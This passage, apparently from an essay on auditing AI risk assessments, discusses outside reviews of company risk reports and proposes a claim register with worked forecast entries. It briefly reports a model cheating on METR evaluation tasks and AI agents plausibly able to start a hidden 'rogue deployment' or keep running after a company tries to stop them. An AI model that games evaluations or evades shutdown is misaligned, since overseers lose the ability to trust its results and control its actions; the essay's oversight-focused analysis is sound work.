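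| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Redactions can remove much of the evidence from an outside review even when the company has no veto. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they can't check how METR reached its estimate, and a later reviewer may not be able to either.

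OpenAI's right to request delays could matter too. If an assessor finds a mistake in a system card but publishes its report months later, people may already have moved on to the next model.

The companies have a good argument for working with reviewers this way. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from the arrangement it recommends, but the missing filters support its case, because a reviewer who had only the February report could hardly have discovered a gap on platforms the report didn't consider.

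Anthropic also had its own Mythos 5 model review the draft August report, so this reviewer had plenty of access but no independence. The model could read internal messages, documents and code, and was asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes it produced a review that called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but said one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The review also criticised Anthropic for redacting an important incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but still left the incident out.

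### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR doesn't accept money from the companies for its work, but it does accept free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges points out that bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

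METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can probably hire more people. But more staff won't help if reviewers fear losing their access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, was produced on better terms, because none of the companies had the right to approve it. Even so, METR wrote that it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

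METR's criticisms of the staff survey and the early warning threshold show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but it accepted the overall risk rating in both of its reviews of the research sections. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly describes the October misalignment review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. One would expect these results if the ratings were right, or if the reviewer was prepared to criticise details but not to challenge the conclusion.

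A second reviewer, whom Anthropic didn't choose, could help tell these apart. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. It hadn't requested a review when the August report came out, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

The companies' inside knowledge is still valuable. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first, but changed his mind because Anthropic volunteered so much information, some of it alarming. Amodei also points to decisions that cost the company money, such as strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos. These decisions show that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they can't show that a particular rating is accurate. Voluntary candour is also fragile, because a company has a reason to stop correcting its old reports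 if doing so earns it worse headlines than rivals that never check theirs.

### What the law requires

State laws remove some of that choice. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, describes the main duties in three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A company can still move a threshold, but it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

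From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

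The audits will answer part of Gyges's objection, because a developer can't cancel a legal duty when a reviewer becomes inconvenient. But how much they reveal will depend on what the auditors examine. GovAI notes that the California and New York laws built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, the company could easily pass after loosening a threshold, or with a risk rating that had been wrong all year. To find such errors, auditors would also have to compare the previous year's ratings with what the company has since learned about its models and safeguards.

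## A design for an assessment whose errors can be found

An expert panel that reports on AI every year, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, could adopt the ten practices in this table to make its mistakes easy to find.

| Practice | Best evidence | Strength of the evidence | Use in AI publications so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim register, frozen at publication | Scoring theory; the scored Canadian intelligence forecasts | Strong for finding errors, weak for improving later editions | State of AI Report, without probabilities |
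| Standing questions, with a free section for new matters | Repeated surveys of AI researchers | Good for comparing editions, none for the free section | AI100 |
| Probabilities printed next to words | Experiments with readers in 24 countries | Strong for readers' understanding | Forecasting panels |
| Baseline forecast | Scoring theory; the 2022 forecasting tournament | Strong | Forecasting researchers |
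| Old and new measures run together for at least one edition | The 1988 repeat of the American reading test | Strong | METR, for 14 systems |
| Grading by people who did not write the claim | Experiments on hindsight bias | Indirect | Outside reviews of company risk reports |
| Opening chapter that scores the last edition | The UK budget office's yearly reviews | Weak, from one body | Only authors who grade themselves |
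| Log of changed framings, with reasons | AI100's 2021 preface | Weak | AI100, in part |
| Recorded dissent | Tournaments that kept each person's forecast | Indirect | Forecasting panels |
| Dated corrections between editions | METR's public log | Weak, from one body | METR |

Nobody has shown that any of the ten practices makes an AI panel's next edition more accurate. In that sense all ten are untested for AI, including any already in use.

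A panel could run a modest test itself. The editors of the 2026 International AI Safety Report could keep a register for all 16 of its sections. Before the next edition is drafted, they could give the scores and diagnoses to the writers of only eight sections, chosen at random. Sixteen sections are too few for a firm answer, and writers talk to each other, but the comparison would require almost nothing extra.

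### Writing the register

A *claim register* is a public list of a report's checkable claims, with probabilities, dates and rules for resolving them. The panel's secretariat would publish it on the same day as the report and give a copy to an archive it doesn't control, so that nobody can reword an entry without being noticed after claims turn out to be wrong.

Writing the entries can expose mistakes before publication. Bengio and colleagues forecast at the start of their section on future capabilities that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few pages later, they say it could grow roughly 3,000-fold by 2030 if it keeps increasing about fivefold a year. Three years of fivefold growth gives 125 and five years gives 3,125, so the two figures may cover different periods. Anyone who had to turn both sentences into one entry would have noticed the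 discrepancy and asked the writers which figure they meant.

Other sentences in that section could go into a register almost unchanged. According to one, experts saw a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy by 2027 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The entry would only need to specify whether "by 2027" includes that year and whose test result counts.

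About 60 entries per edition seems a reasonable start. That is more than the 44 independent claims needed to detect a serious calibration error, although claims that share a cause will provide less evidence.

Authors may be tempted to fill the list with safe claims. The State of AI Report acknowledges that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". But good intentions are a weak safeguard when a panel's sponsors will read the scores, so an outsider should choose the claims, and the headline score should be the improvement over the baseline.

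Authors could also protect themselves by writing vaguer sentences, which is harder to stop. When the summary contains "could" or "may", the person choosing claims can ask each author privately for a probability and print the median next to the word, as in "could (about 25%)". If the authors refuse, the sentence can be marked in the register as "no probability given".

### One sentence through two editions

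In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite METR's finding that AI systems could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that the length of such tasks was doubling every seven months. If the trend continues, they write, "AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027". On the next page, they date the same milestone to 2027–2028.

Summaries can easily omit the success rate. The press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says AI systems were already completing some tasks of "multiple hours" in 2025, which is true at 50% success but not at 80%. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeats the projection for 2027 and 2030 without a success rate and links it to a threat to jobs.

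Readers can't reliably convert the task length a system manages at 50% success into the length it manages at 80%, because the ratio between the two varies across systems. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed tasks of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about four. For systems released between November 2025 and April 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives ratios from roughly four to ten.

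The dates are ambiguous too. Starting from half an hour at the end of November 2025, doubling every seven months gives 1.8 hours by the start of 2027 and about six hours by the end of that year. Only the second figure counts as "several" hours. The entry below still uses the earlier date, so that the next edition can score it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | METR lists an 80% time horizon of at least three hours for any AI system |
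| Deadline | 31 December 2026 |
| Source | METR's time-horizon page as it stands that day, with an archived copy |
| Set of tasks | The set METR then treats as current; graders also record results on the older set |
| Cheating | A run in which the system cheats counts as a failure |
| Writers' probability | 25% |
| Baseline | 43% |

The 2026 edition gave no probability, so the 25% is an illustration. It is close to what the edition's own trend implies if about two-thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of two of the trend line. The baseline applies the same spread to the faster trend since 2023. That trend had a doubling time of 165 days on METR's first set of tasks, which gives a central forecast of 2.6 hours.

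The rule about cheating can decide an assessment's result. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the system cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

*Resolving it.* METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026. Metavert lists the model's 80% horizon as 3.1 hours, with a range of 1.6 to 6.7, so the event happened almost eight months before the deadline. The verdict stays provisional until the deadline because METR sometimes corrects its figures. A cut of 20%, the largest in its March correction, would lower the estimate to 2.5 hours.

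A "no" would have been harder to interpret. METR warns that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models and lists several recent models it hasn't measured. Before Mythos Preview, the highest figure on Metavert's list was 90 minutes.

The choice of source matters even more than the choice of date. Naam estimates that by September 2026 the best systems would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. His comparison gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own internal work. So a reviewer could answer 12 minutes if the entry referred to real work inside a company, 3.1 hours if it referred to METR's published result, or 26.7 hours if it referred to an extrapolation from other tests.

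The writers' 25% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.56, which is worse than the 0.32 a simple baseline rule gets for its 43% forecast. The writers' score means little until graders combine it with the other 59.

*Finding the cause.* The table replaces the forecast's ingredients one at a time, for the five months from November 2025 to April 2026.

| Calculation | 80% horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|
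| Start at 30 minutes, double every seven months | 49 minutes |
| Start at 49 minutes, double every seven months | 80 minutes |
| Start at 49 minutes, double every 129 days | 111 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 186 minutes (range 96 to 402) |

The second starting point is the result for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on METR's newer tasks. By that measure, the best systems had already reached the level that the writers' trend implies for April. The 129-day figure is METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023.

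The forecast falls inside the measurement's range with both changes but not with the first alone, which suggests that the growth rate was wrong as well as the starting point. This evidence is weak because it comes from one system that stands out from the others on the list. The measurement also has known biases in both directions. METR expects errors in its task lengths to push 80% horizons down, but leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the figures for most recent models.

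The new tasks came out in January 2026, after the edition's evidence cut-off, so the outdated starting point wasn't a careless mistake. But the writers could have checked the growth rate, because the older data already showed the faster trend since 2023.

*Correcting it.* The 2027 edition could then print something like this:

> In 2026 we wrote that AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027. We meant self-contained software tasks, at an 80% success rate. METR published a result of 3.1 hours in May 2026, sooner than our trend implied. We had used the average growth rate since 2019, although growth has been faster since 2023. We now start from the recent rate and publish both rates. This result does not show that AI can do several hours of ordinary office work unaided.

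The next entry would need a new rule for the set of tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, using harder tasks than before. A forecast for 2027 that didn't name its set of tasks could come true or fail because the tasks had changed.

### An entry for a rare catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. The entry below relies on an early indicator, and all its numbers are illustrative.

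| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | By 31 December 2030, AI agents operate outside anyone's control for 30 days and cause over $1 billion of damage |
| Probability | 1% |
| Indicator | By 31 December 2027, an independent evaluator with inside access concludes that agents at an AI company could keep running for a month after the company began trying to stop them |
| Probability of the indicator | 20% |
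| New probability of the outcome if the indicator occurs | 3% |
| New probability if it doesn't | 0.5% |
| Void if | No independent evaluator gets inside access |

The writers' two later estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, have to average to their estimate today. They give the indicator a 20% chance of appearing, so the average is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%, which matches today's estimate. If they had written 3% and 1%, the average would be 1.4%, and they should already believe 1.4% today. The check also prevents writers from treating every possible result as a reason for more alarm, or every possible result as a reason for less.

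A good indicator must have an uncertain outcome. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Hacking skill is relevant because an agent that escaped would probably need to break into other computers. But suppose the writers were already 95% sure that the figure would pass 80% by the end of 2027. Passing 80% could then raise their 1% estimate to at most 1%/0.95, or about 1.05%.

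The indicator must also be harder to achieve than what has already happened. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they run without people knowing. Starting one is much easier than keeping it going while the company tries to shut it down, so the entry uses the latter as its indicator.

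Graders can score the 20% in early 2028, but not the 1%, which the register should mark as untested. Even if the indicator occurs, the writers' view that it makes a catastrophe six times as likely remains a judgement.

### Who grades, and who can object

Two people who didn't write the claim should grade it separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The writers can publish a reply but can't change the verdict. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters should similarly be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. By that standard, AI companies' staff can't grade claims about their own models, though they may be the only people who have the data.

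Some evidence from similar tasks suggests that AI tools could do much of the routine work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a system may have cheated, and several people then check those runs before deciding. AI wrote practically all the code that the blogger ErnestScribbler used to recalculate METR's time horizons, which let one person audit an influential measure. Paleka and colleagues reported error rates of 1–5% on the task most similar to this one, which would mean between one and three wrong verdicts in 60.

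None of this shows how many important claims a tool would miss in a long report written by a committee. The secretariat could find out with little work by having two people extract the claims from one chapter by hand, then comparing their list with the tool's. It should run this test on publication day, because a later model's training data may include evidence of which claims failed.

If people recheck only those of the tool's verdicts that the writers complain about, they will correct errors that hurt the writers and leave errors in their favor. Rechecking a random sample of all the verdicts avoids this. Using models from two developers would also be prudent, since many of the claims will concern the companies that make the models.

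Governments may resist a public record of errors in a report they paid for or endorsed. The International AI Safety Report is better protected from such pressure than the IPCC's reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. The AI report's writers have full discretion over its content, and its advisory panel of country nominees gives only technical feedback. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed dividing the work between a broad process led by the UN and a narrower scientific one outside it. This would let the scientific report keep a register of its errors even if governments blocked one at the UN.

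A panel with less freedom could borrow from METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions. It could let any government object to an entry, provided the register lists the objection and who made it. The best time to agree on this is before the first scores exist, when nobody knows whom they will embarrass. No rule about publication can prevent a sponsor from withdrawing its money, however.

### Recording disagreement

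A consensus sentence can hide a wide range of opinion. If 12 writers give probabilities between 5% and 70%, the register should include that range and the median, and any writer should be able to add a short dissent. Sarma and colleagues go further, arguing that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus" because officials need to know whether experts differ about facts, models or values.

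Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly differ over how technology and history work. Evidence from next year's tests won't settle that disagreement, so anyone who writes a dissent should state which observation, if any, would change their mind.

For example, the 2026 International AI Safety Report cites a pilot study on whether AI progress might speed up so much that two years bring as much as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. But in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether AI will reach that level, which evaluators may be able to observe within a few years. A register entry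 for that question would be more useful than a sentence reporting that experts disagree.

### Keeping old questions and adding new ones

Fixed questions will miss new developments, as the eight areas of city life in the first AI100 report did. Having only about ten standing questions would leave room for a free section on subjects they don't cover, and its writers should include people from outside the panel. A subject that appears there in two consecutive editions becomes a standing question. When the panel wants to drop or reword an old question, it answers both the old and new versions for one edition.

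This design is a guess about what would work. A free section makes room for new subjects but doesn't ensure that anyone notices them, and the outsiders may overlook the same things as the panel.

The *framing log* records changes in how the report presents its subject, including changes that seem too small to mention. For example, Bengio and colleagues measured task length at 50% success in October 2025, but their February 2026 list of key developments used a figure that matches 80%. The log entry might read:

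> In February 2026, we changed the success rate used for our main task-length figure from 50% to 80%, because most professional work needs more reliability than one success in two. This change lowers the figure for the best systems from over two hours to about half an hour, with no change in the systems themselves. We still give the 50% figure in section 1.2.

The reason is plausible, but only the writers can say whether it was theirs. Bengio and colleagues do write that even 80% is probably too low for many professional uses.

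The log should also list which body will take over checking claims that the report has stopped covering, such as the 2025 edition's claims on copyright and privacy. If no other body agrees to check them, the log should include a note saying so.

### Corrections between editions

Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem and have developed *living* systematic reviews. An ordinary systematic review is based on a single search for every relevant study. For a living review, researchers repeat the search on a fixed schedule, often monthly, and update the review when new studies could change its conclusions. They used the method heavily for COVID-19 treatments, where evidence was also arriving faster than journals could publish it.

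The method will be harder to apply to AI. Trials of a drug often measure the same outcome, such as deaths within 28 days, so reviewers can add a new trial to the old ones. AI developers change both the systems and the tests, so a new result may need linking before anyone can compare it with an old one. Living reviews also require steady work from people who have other jobs. A panel could limit this work by monitoring only its summary and its register, roughly 100 sentences in all.

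Each correction would carry a date, link to the old sentence and have one of these labels:

- *wrong when written*, for mistakes the writers could have avoided;
- *out of date*, for claims that were right until the evidence changed;
- *disputed*, where the writers and a critic still disagree.

The labels distinguish carelessness from the normal way a report becomes outdated, so writers should find it easier to admit that a finding is outdated. They also provide a way to account for new evidence, which the IPCC's correction procedure lacks.

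Some events should prompt a fuller review. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI completing on its own software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. If a panel names its triggers at publication, it can't later claim that an awkward development was too minor for an update.

### What it would cost

These estimates are rough guesses for a report with 60 entries.

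| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims and writing entries | 3 hours each | 180 |
| Collecting private probabilities | 12 writers, 5 minutes per claim | 60 |
| Grading | 2 graders, 1.5 hours per claim | 180 |
| Finding the causes of misses | 15 misses, 12 hours each | 180 |
| Opening chapter, framing log and dissents | | 200 |
| Corrections between editions | 4 hours a week | 200 |
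| Total | | About 1,000 |

A full-time employee works roughly 1,600 hours a year, so the total is a little under two-thirds of one job. If the true total is double our guesses, it is one and a quarter jobs. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists 14 people in its secretariat and more than 30 writers. The extra work is a weak objection for a report of that size, but a stronger one for a small think tank, where one extra job might be a third of the staff.

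The total excludes running old and new tests together, which the testing organisations would have to do. METR needs at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs to measure a system, so retesting five older systems one after another could take more than two months. AI tools may reduce the time needed to extract and resolve claims, but they will probably save less time on finding causes, because someone has to decide which of several plausible explanations to believe.

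A panel with only a few weeks for this work should use them to write down 20 claims, give each a probability, and freeze the record. It can find graders and look for the causes of errors years later, but by then its writers will no longer be able to say reliably what they believed before they knew the outcome.
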